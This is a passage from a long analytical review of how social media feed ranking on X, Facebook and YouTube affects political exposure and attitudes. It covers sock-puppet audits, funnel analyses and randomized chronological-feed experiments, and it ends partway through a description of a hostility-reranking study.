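Comparing the two groups is harder with real users. Researchers often infer people's politics from what they like and follow, but the platform uses the same behaviour to personalize the feed. Suppose X happens to show a moderate user mostly conservative posts, and the user likes some of them. A researcher may then classify the user as conservative and find that X shows conservative posts to conservatives. Morosini and colleagues avoid this circularity by fixing each character's politics before the account receives its first post. Asking real users about their politics helps too, though years of earlier feeds may have influenced their answers.

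The audit also randomly varied the age, gender or location that X could see or infer, without changing the character's behaviour. These changes made little difference on average, but joint tests suggested that their effect varied between characters.

GPT-4o may not like the same posts as the people it imitates, and its instructions nudged it to act on at least one post in five. These limitations affect whether real users would see the same amplification more than they affect the comparison between an account's two feeds. The accounts were also new and followed users chosen from X's suggestions, so X had influenced the chronological baseline before the audit began. The "For You" feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of ordering.

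### The follow network against the ranking

The accounts a user follows may contribute more to a one-sided feed than the ranking does. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, compared the two during the 2022 US midterm elections. They created 20 sock-puppet accounts using the same methods as in their audit of "Who to Follow". Because of Twitter's restrictions, they collected complete data for only 18 accounts, of which five had left-leaning networks, five right-leaning and eight neutral.

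From 2 to 25 November, each account logged in twice a day and saved the first 50 tweets from both feeds, 90,544 tweets in all. The researchers scored each tweet's author as −1 for left-leaning, 1 for right-leaning and 0 for neither, then estimated how the average score varied:

| Comparison | Difference in authors' average score |
|---|---|
| Ranked feed, compared with chronological | 0.12 further right |
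| Neutral network, compared with left-leaning | 0.69 further right |
| Right-leaning network, compared with left-leaning | 1.54 further right |

The follow network therefore predicted the feed's slant much better than the ranking did, so the network matters a great deal. This is not evidence that users are responsible for the network, because these accounts had no preferences. They followed whoever a rule selected, and for half of them the rule was to accept Twitter's own suggestions. Duskin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that user preference, rather than the algorithm, is the main driver of exposure.

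The researchers measured the 1.54 gap between networks on opposite sides of American politics, and two similar networks would have differed much less. The accounts never liked or replied to anything, so the ranking algorithm had little data on their behaviour. Ranking might have had more effect on active users' feeds.

Even the small shift to the right doesn't necessarily mean that the ranked feed showed more conservative tweets. For left-leaning accounts, election tweets fell from 30.5 percent of the chronological feed to 24.9 percent of the ranked one. When a tweet by a sports reporter replaces one by a Democratic politician, the author score changes from −1 to 0, which counts as a move to the right. This explanation doesn't work for accounts with right-leaning networks, because replacing right-leaning authors with sports reporters would have moved their scores to the left.

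The same audit shows how much a ratio can depend on its denominator. For left-leaning accounts, the ranking seems to have suppressed links to unreliable websites as a share of tweets, from 0.7 percent in the chronological feeds to 0.1 percent in the ranked ones. As a share of all links, however, they rose from 3.8 to 9.0 percent. Both results are correct, because the ranked feeds contained very few links of any kind (157, compared with 2,412 in the chronological feeds).

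### Hostile posts

A ranking can change how hostile a feed is, as well as its slant. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied hostility in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed an extension that collected the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets in mixed order.

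Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan than the chronological tweets, by 0.24 standard deviations, and expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by the same amount. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the tweets.

Milli and colleagues tested one possible defence of the ranking, that it gives people what they want, by asking participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these. Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. A feed that predicts what people will react to can evidently differ from one they would choose.

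But a feed that people would choose may not be more balanced. When the researchers re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by these stated preferences, hostility fell, mostly because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. This result is limited by the small pool of tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking. Users might welcome civil posts by opponents if there were any to choose from.

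The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier ranking may have influenced whom participants followed, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds.

### Values and replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked whether the ranking favours posts that express the values users say they hold. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to rate posts for 19 values, including caring, tradition and societal security. They then measured which posts from followed accounts were more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This keeps the pool of posts the same, unlike a comparison of two whole feeds.

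For each user, they compared the order of importance the user gave the 19 values with how common each value was in posts from the accounts the user followed, and with how strongly the ranking favoured it. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The average correlation was 0.30 for the followed accounts' posts and −0.15 for the ranking's selection from them. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and the ranking then tended to favour the posts that matched those values less well. The resulting feed could still match users' values overall, but less closely than a random selection of the same posts would.

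The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain this. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they often replied to people they disagreed with. The correlation between users' values and the posts they replied to was near zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat keeps arguing with posts about tradition, the system may show them more of these posts, which would lead to more arguments.

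This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. It also relies on little data. They had 961 rated acts of engagement from 149 people, so if 6.8 percent of those were replies, there were only about 65. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, goes too far in stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the opposite was true of likes and reposts.

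A feed can also clash with a user's values without exposing them to political opponents. For example, a progressive who values caring may see less of it because the ranking has demoted a friend's nonpartisan post about volunteering.

### From shared to shown to clicked

A decade earlier, Facebook's researchers tried to divide responsibility between the ranking and users. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic studied 10.1 million American users who stated their political leaning on their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, friends shared links to political and other serious news with these users about 3.8 billion times. The links appeared on users' screens 903 million times, and users clicked on them 59 million times.

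At each stage, the researchers measured how much of the news was cross-cutting, meaning shared mainly by the other side. After ranking, cross-cutting articles were 8 percent less likely to appear for liberals than articles from their own side, and 5 percent less likely for conservatives. Liberals were then 6 percent less likely to click on the cross-cutting articles they were shown, and conservatives 17 percent less likely. The last two rows below apply these percentages to the shares in the second row.

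| Stage | Cross-cutting news, liberals | Cross-cutting news, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking had slightly more effect than users' choices about what to click.

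The split between ranking and choice also depends on which we count first. Suppose Dana's friends share 100 articles from the other side, and Dana would click on 20 of them if the feed showed them all. The ranking predicts clicks well and hides 50 of the 80 that Dana would have ignored. If we count the ranking first, as the funnel does, it removes 50 articles and Dana's choice removes the other 30. If we count Dana's choice first, it removes all 80 and the ranking removes none.

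A feed that showed Dana everything would double the number of articles Dana sees from the other side, from 50 to 100, without adding any clicks. A single percentage for the algorithm's share of responsibility therefore can't describe the ranking's effect on both what Dana sees and what Dana reads.

The largest drop for liberals, from 45 to 24 percent, happens before the feed ranks anything. It reflects who their friends are and what those friends share. Bakshy and colleagues take these friendships as given, although Facebook had been suggesting friends since 2008. If its suggestions made users' circles more alike or more mixed, the analysis would attribute that effect to users' networks rather than to Facebook. The ranking step also partly reflects users' choices, because the ranking used their earlier clicks.

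Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues applied the same approach to 208 million American Facebook users during the 2020 election. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), a summary published by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that liberals and conservatives were largely separate audiences for news. The separation was greater in the news users saw than in the news they could have seen, and greater still in the news they engaged with. In *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, David Lazer, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News that pages and groups were a larger source of this segregation than posts by other users. A study of friendships alone would therefore miss much of it.

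The funnel compares the ranked feed with everything available, including posts that nobody would have scrolled far enough to see, so an increase in segregation at the ranking step doesn't mean that a chronological feed would be less segregated. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 study, points to a related experiment in which ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources compared with a chronological feed. Duskin and colleagues say the same experiment found that ranking increased the proportion of content from like-minded sources. Both can be true if the chronological feed contained more politics overall.

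A newer study seems to reverse the 2015 conclusion. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, used a language model to rate the slant of about a million American news articles from 2019. They then calculated

index = (average slant for Republicans − average slant for Democrats) / width of the scale

Braghieri and colleagues' polarization index measures the difference between the articles that opposing partisans are shown or click on, not between their opinions. The index was 0.16 for the articles people clicked on and 0.13 for the articles Facebook showed them. Using unrounded values, 83 percent of the gap in what partisans clicked on was already present in what Facebook showed them.

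The 83 percent cannot be attributed to ranking alone, because the articles users see also depend on their friends and the pages they follow. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that a feed of only friends' posts would produce at least 60 percent of the gap in exposure, though they describe this as a rough calculation rather than a breakdown of causes. The estimate also takes its friendship figures from the 2015 study, so it does not separate out Facebook's own influence on friendships.

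An audit that rates outlets rather than individual articles will also miss differences between people who read the same outlet, such as a conservative and a liberal who choose different columnists in the *New York Times*. When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average slant, the index for clicks fell from 0.16 to 0.10.

### Taking the user out

A click on a recommendation doesn't show that the recommendation made a difference. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon shopper who looks at winter gloves and then clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates based on counting clicks attribute 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity to recommendations, which probably overstates their effect.

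Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices by replaying real people's viewing. They took sequences of 120 videos from the browsing records of American users. For each sequence, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube would infer the same preferences for all of them. One bot then watched the user's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video, and the third a random video from the homepage.

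The researchers defined

preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos

If the user's later videos average 0.20 on a scale of partisanship and the bot's average 0.08, preference is the difference, 0.12. A positive number means that the user's videos were more partisan, on average, than those of someone who simply accepted the recommendations.

The first experiment used 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. Bots that followed recommendations generally watched less partisan videos than the real users did, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users. In a second experiment, bots trained on far-right videos switched to watching what a moderate user had watched. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

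This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not pull passive viewers steadily towards the extremes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues caution that it is not evidence about YouTube before the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

The study is weaker evidence that recommendations moderate what real people watch. The real users were also shown recommendations, so their viewing didn't reflect their preferences alone. Suppose YouTube recommends videos to a partisan user that average 0.08 in partisanship, most of them mild but a few at 0.30. A bot that picks at random averages 0.08, while the user picks enough of the partisan videos to average 0.20. By the study's definition, the recommendations have a moderating effect. But if the user would have found only milder videos without them, and averaged 0.10, the recommendations doubled the partisanship of the user's viewing.

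The bots therefore show what would happen if users stopped choosing what to watch. To measure the effect of YouTube's recommendations, researchers need to compare what similar users choose under the current system with what they choose under a different one, or with no recommendations.

### From exposure to opinion

An audit can provide everything needed to attribute a change in exposure, including a named baseline and the size of the change. In November 2024, for example, X's "For You" feed showed the accounts run by Morosini and colleagues about 4.5 more polarizing posts per 100 than the "Following" feed did. This difference is an effect of switching feeds, at least for accounts that behave like these.

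The effect on opinion also depends on how people respond to the posts. Suppose an audit finds that ranking adds 5 hostile posts to every 100. If reading them makes users colder towards the other side, affective polarization rises. If users are already used to such posts, it may not change. If hostility from their own side puts them off, it may fall. The audit would give the same result in all three cases. It is also unclear whether the extra right-leaning posts that X showed to left-leaning accounts would soften or harden a real person's views.

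Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring how people respond to a feed's content. After each political tweet, participants reported how they felt about the other side, and they felt 0.17 standard deviations worse after tweets from the ranked feed. But every participant read a mix of tweets from both feeds, so no group used only one. These immediate reactions may also fade by the next day, or build up over months of similar tweets.

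Attributing a change of opinion to a feed takes a randomized experiment. A feed may change what people see without changing their opinions as much, as the title of a paper on one set of YouTube experiments suggests: *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

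## Does switching feed ranking on or off change political attitudes?

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics run an experiment on Facebook and Instagram comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones. Three years later, four researchers ran a similar one on X without the company's help. Only the X team separately studied people who were already using a chronological feed.

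### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) describes the Meta experiment. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a summary from Guess's university. They had accepted survey invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed. The team had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both affective polarization and polarization on issues (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

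The switch changed what people saw on Facebook. The table combines figures from Iyer and from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The approximate figures are the average shares adjusted by the reported percentage changes.

| Content on Facebook | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| From politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
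| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Political | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | about 1.8% |

Switching to the chronological feed also cut participants' time on Facebook by about a fifth. Those with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time there than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more.

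Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or self-reported turnout. With so many participants, the researchers would probably have detected a moderate or large effect.

The experiment is a weaker test of the filter bubble than it looks, because the chronological feed was about as one-sided as the ranked one. It showed users less from both like-minded and opposing sources and more from moderate or mixed ones. Among content from sources with a clear leaning, 72 percent came from the user's own side in both feeds. The experiment therefore shows that less time on Facebook and a more civil but less trustworthy feed did not noticeably change polarization in three months. It provides little evidence about what a more balanced feed would do.

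Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the wider research project, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already existed for a long time, or that people also get political information elsewhere. Some participants in the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which rank their feeds too. Participants' friends kept ranked feeds, so the experiment could not detect changes that appear only when everyone switches. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) found such a change, a fall in segregation, in a simulation of Italian Twitter.

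The experiment depended on Meta's involvement. The company could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to evaluate the collaboration, considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Which ranking did Meta's experiment test?

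During the experiment, Meta changed the ranked feed used for comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that around the election the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate the measures' effect. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 percent lower than in the surrounding months. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary measures may account for a considerable part of that gap.

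For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the measures caused the whole 24 percent drop, affected only ranked feeds, and were in force for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the gap would have been about 32 percent instead of 41. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and Meta has not disclosed when most of the measures took effect. The 24 percent also comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the end of an election campaign could change what people read even if the ranking stayed the same.

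Despite this objection, Guess and colleagues still made a randomized comparison of chronological feeds with Facebook's ranking as it ran that autumn, including the emergency measures, and they had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. But the objection does make it harder to generalize their result to Facebook's ordinary ranking. If the measures made the ranked feed less divisive as well as more trustworthy, the experiment may have understated the effect of ordinary ranking on polarization. Bagchi and colleagues raise the possibility that the measures affected other results too, but they have no data on attitudes.

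Researchers preregister experiments like this one, but platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could therefore improve its ranking while it knows researchers are watching. To attribute an outcome to a ranking system, an auditor needs a named baseline feed and a record of which version of the system was running.

### Two experiments at once on X

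In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) were able to run an experiment without X's cooperation because X lets users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov. They surveyed participants in July 2023, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them again. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

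Before the experiment, 76 percent of the participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch, which allowed Gauthier and colleagues to estimate two effects:

effect of switching on = outcome(chronological → ranked) − outcome(chronological → chronological)

effect of switching off = outcome(ranked → chronological) − outcome(ranked → ranked)

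Each arrow points from the feed people had used before to the one the researchers assigned. Feeds were randomly assigned, so the difference in each line estimates the causal effect of switching for people with that starting feed. Gauthier and colleagues grouped people by assigned feed whether or not they stuck to it, because those who did may differ from those who didn't.

In the second survey, participants ranked policy areas by priority and gave their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. They also reported their party and how warmly they felt towards Democrats and Republicans. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative attitudes, or stronger partisanship and affective polarization. Figures in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

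| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | (−0.06) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | (+0.04) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | (0.00) |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | (+0.01) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | (+0.02) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | (0.00) | (0.00) |

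Switching ranking on moved people's attitudes to the right, and switching it off did not move them back. The effect of switching it on was modest, at 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 percent of it. Still, this came from changing one setting in one app for seven weeks. Among people who switched ranking on, 25 percent considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

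### What the ranked feed contained

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of both feeds. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3 percent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common, and posts by news organizations were 58 percent less common.

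About 17 percent of posts in the ranked feed were conservative and 33 percent were liberal, which is unsurprising given that 46 percent of the participants were Democrats and 21 percent were Republicans. But ranking did change the mix relative to the baseline feed.

X may have promoted conservative activists because their posts were popular, rather than for a political aim. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), reads the result this way and adds that ranking for engagement could favour other political positions in other countries. X's motive does not affect whether the difference in attitudes can be attributed to ranking, since attitudes would have differed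 under the baseline feed in either case.

Switching ranking on also changed whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the experiment. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative political activists. Follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly, and switching ranking off had no significant effect on follows of any type of account.

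### Why switching off may not undo the effect

University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) calls the asymmetry "very surprising at first". Gauthier and colleagues explain it by the accounts users follow. Someone who discovers a conservative activist in the ranked feed and follows that account will still see its posts after switching to the chronological feed. Similarly, the favoured accounts in Lum and Lazovich's simulation kept their advantage in the chronological feed.

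To test this, Gauthier and colleagues compared only chronological feeds, which the browser extension saved even for participants who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed. Ranking does not select the posts in a chronological feed, so differences between the groups' chronological feeds should come mainly from whom people follow. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who had switched ranking on had 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not. The share of such posts was 9 percentage points higher, at roughly 24 in every 100 instead of 15. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

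By this estimate, new follows changed people's feeds more than the ranking itself did, since conservative posts were only about 3 percentage points more common in a ranked feed than in the same person's chronological feed. But the estimate for new follows is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 16 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the experiment. If 24 percent of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, the comparison involves about 140 people.

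The attitudes of the four groups also fit the idea of a lasting effect. The table gives their raw averages.

| Feed before → during the experiment | People | Republican priorities (0–100) | Investigating Trump is unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 626 | 37.8 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → ranked | 580 | 42.5 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked → ranked | 1,918 | 43.3 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
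| Ranked → chronological | 1,841 | 44.3 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout had noticeably different attitudes from the other groups. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, people who had started on the chronological feed had attitudes close to those of long-standing ranked-feed users. Long-standing ranked-feed users who spent seven weeks without ranking changed little. We would expect this pattern if ranking changes attitudes within weeks and the change lasts after ranking is turned off. But people were not randomly assigned to their starting feeds, so part of the resemblance between those who started on different feeds could be a coincidence.

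The data were sufficient to detect an effect of switching ranking off as large as the effect of switching it on. The estimate for all attitudes combined was 0.02 standard deviations, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 in either direction. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been near −0.12, far outside that range.

The new follows explain the asymmetry less completely than the university's summary suggests. Gauthier and colleagues show that ranking changed both follows and attitudes, but not how much of the change in attitudes was due to the new follows. People might have been persuaded by posts in the ranked feed and kept their new opinions, in which case the new follows would be a side effect. A new experiment could test this by switching ranking on for everyone but preventing a random half from following new accounts. If attitudes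 shifted equally in both halves, the new follows would not be an important mediator.

The results for people who started on the chronological feed are also puzzling, because many of them had probably used a ranked feed after Twitter made ranking the default in 2016. If the effects of ranking lasted indefinitely, these people should already have had them when the experiment began. They may have left the ranked feed before its content took on the slant that Gauthier and colleagues measured, or the effects may fade after more than seven weeks. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

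### What a switch-off test measures

Meta's default feeds had been ranked for years, so the Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues in effect tested what happens when ranking is switched off. It found no change in political attitudes, and switching ranking off on X did not change them either. The two experiments' main findings differ because only the X team could also test switching ranking on.

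An auditor who wants to know what ranking has done to a population needs a different comparison from the one that a switch-off test provides. If *Y*(past, present) is the average attitude of people with a given past and present feed, then

total effect of ranking = *Y*(ranked, ranked) − *Y*(chronological, chronological)

effect that a switch-off test can detect = *Y*(ranked, ranked) − *Y*(ranked, chronological)

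A test that turns ranking off measures ranking's full effect only if people who give up the ranked feed soon become like people who never had it. In the X data on anti-Zelensky sentiment, people who kept the ranked feed differed by 7.6 percentage points from people who never had it, but by only 0.8 points from people who gave it up. Ranking may not explain all of the 7.6-point difference, because people chose their starting feeds, but the difference illustrates how a switch-off test can miss an effect that ranking has already had. A result of zero in such a test supports the conclusion that turning ranking off won't help much within the period studied, but it doesn't show that ranking never had an effect.

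Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Facebook experiment could also have found no change because users kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. This is possible but untested, since nobody has published a comparable experiment that switches ranking on for Facebook users. The explanation may not apply to Facebook, which connects friends and relatives as well as strangers, and whose users may be less inclined to follow political activists.

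### How much weight the X result can bear

The main limit on how widely the result applies is that participants had chosen their own starting feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not adjust for unmeasured traits. For example, people who change a default setting may want more control and may react differently to the same posts. The estimated effect of switching ranking on still comes from random assignment among people who had chosen the chronological feed, but the 76 percent who had kept the default might have reacted differently when they first encountered ranking.

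The group that switched ranking on was also small, with 580 people compared to 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The 95 percent confidence interval for all attitudes combined runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly twice the estimate. This combined index includes every question about policy and current news, so a chance finding is less likely than if the researchers had picked out one striking question.

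The researchers relied on most participants to report which feed they used. About 85 percent said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time, though they had a reason to exaggerate because they were paid to stay on it. The researchers could check the setting directly for participants with the browser extension, and 89 percent of them were on the assigned feed. Participants who switched feeds would make the two groups' experiences more alike, which would usually hide an effect rather than create one.

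The result comes from active American users of X in the summer of 2023. Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects among people who use the platform less. They also acknowledge that X could have altered its algorithm during the experiment without their knowledge, the problem Bagchi and colleagues identified at Meta. Celia Díaz Catalán, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the study gives no information about people new to X. If lasting follows explain the result, those users' first weeks on the platform may matter most.

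### A shift to the right without more hostility

In the X experiment, switching ranking on changed the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization by −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so an effect as large as the one on policy and news attitudes is very unlikely. Auditors who measured only affective polarization would have found no effect and might have cleared the feed, even though it had changed what people thought about a war and a criminal investigation.

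A shift in average attitudes is not necessarily polarization, since the average can move while people stay as far apart as before. Suppose Democrats average −1 on a scale of conservatism and everyone else averages +1. If ranking moves both groups 0.1 to the right, the gap between them is still 2. If it moves only the second group, the gap grows to 2.1. If it moves only the Democrats, the gap shrinks to 1.9.

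Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn, however, that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, ranking moved the parties' opinions on these issues further apart without making their supporters dislike each other more.

The conservative share of political posts was 9.3 percent in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4 percent in their chronological ones. So ranking gave Democrats somewhat more exposure to the other side, but it neither noticeably persuaded them nor changed how they felt about Republicans. This casts some doubt on the hope that more contact with opposing views will bring people together.

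Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and affective polarization are too rigid to change much over short periods, whereas people may still be making up their minds about current events. But seven weeks can be long enough. In another experiment on X, researchers changed affective polarization by moving hostile political posts up or down within the ranked feed.

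## Does changing what the ranking favours change hostility between camps?

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it brought users more politics, less incivility and more untrustworthy news. If some of these changes raise hostility and others lower it, the total effect can be close to zero. Researchers can instead keep the ranking and change one ingredient, such as how often it shows posts from the user's own side or posts that attack the other side:

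effect of the ingredient = outcome(ranking with one rule changed) − outcome(usual ranking)

An experiment that changes what the ranking favours shows how a ranking system could affect its users, but not how the deployed system compares with a chronological feed. For example, moving insults down the feed might make people 2 points warmer towards the other party. If a chronological feed would have contained nearly as many insults as the deployed feed, ranking caused little of the hostility that the change removed.

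### Fewer posts from one's own side

If segregated exposure polarizes people, showing them less from their own side should make them less polarized. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 23,377 American Facebook users. The study was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the chronological-feed experiment and ran over the same three months in 2020. For a random half of the participants, Facebook demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning.

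| Share of the feed | Usual ranking | Own side demoted |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil | 3.15% | 2.81% |

Among posts from sources with a clear leaning, the share from the user's own side fell from 72 to 56 percent. The chronological feed had left that share at 72 percent, so this experiment tests the effect of seeing mostly posts from one's own side much more directly.

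Nyhan and colleagues measured eight outcomes after the election, while participants' feeds were still altered. These were affective polarization, ideological extremity, how closely people's issue positions, views of social groups and choice of candidates each followed their ideology, their beliefs about election misconduct, their views of the electoral system and their respect for election norms. None changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight. They also found no effect among particular groups, such as people with more extreme views or those who had joined Facebook more recently.

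A feed can therefore become much less segregated without its users becoming noticeably less polarized, at least over three months. One reason may be that few of the removed posts were political. The average participant saw 51 fewer posts a day from their own side, and perhaps seven of those were political, since about 14 percent of the posts in participants' usual feeds were. Nyhan and colleagues add that removing like-minded posts may not have the opposite effect of adding them. They did not test an increase, for ethical reasons.

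They also found that participants with the altered feed were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see, and took this as a sign that people seek out congenial content. The ranking could produce the same pattern without any change in users' tastes. Suppose Facebook has ten like-minded posts for a user, who has a 10 percent chance of liking each of five and a 2 percent chance of liking each of the other five. If the feed shows all ten, the average chance is 6 percent. If demotion leaves only the six with the highest predicted engagement, the average rises to 8.7 percent.

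*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that recommending more one-sided videos had little effect on people's policy opinions. It reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. A slanted system offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while a balanced system offered two of each. Compared with the balanced system, the slanted one raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose by 12 points. In one of the three experiments, conservatives and some moderates shifted slightly to the right in their policy opinions.

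With at most four choices, 6 to 12 percentage points amount to only a quarter to a half of one video, in a session that lasted 23 minutes on average. The videos could persuade people, since moderates' opinions depended on whether the researchers had started them with a liberal or a conservative video. The recommendations may have changed too little of what people watched.

### More or less animosity

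A ranking can also favour or demote posts by how hostile they are, whoever wrote them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied how much hostile content people saw on X, without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and reordered it before they saw it. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

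A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
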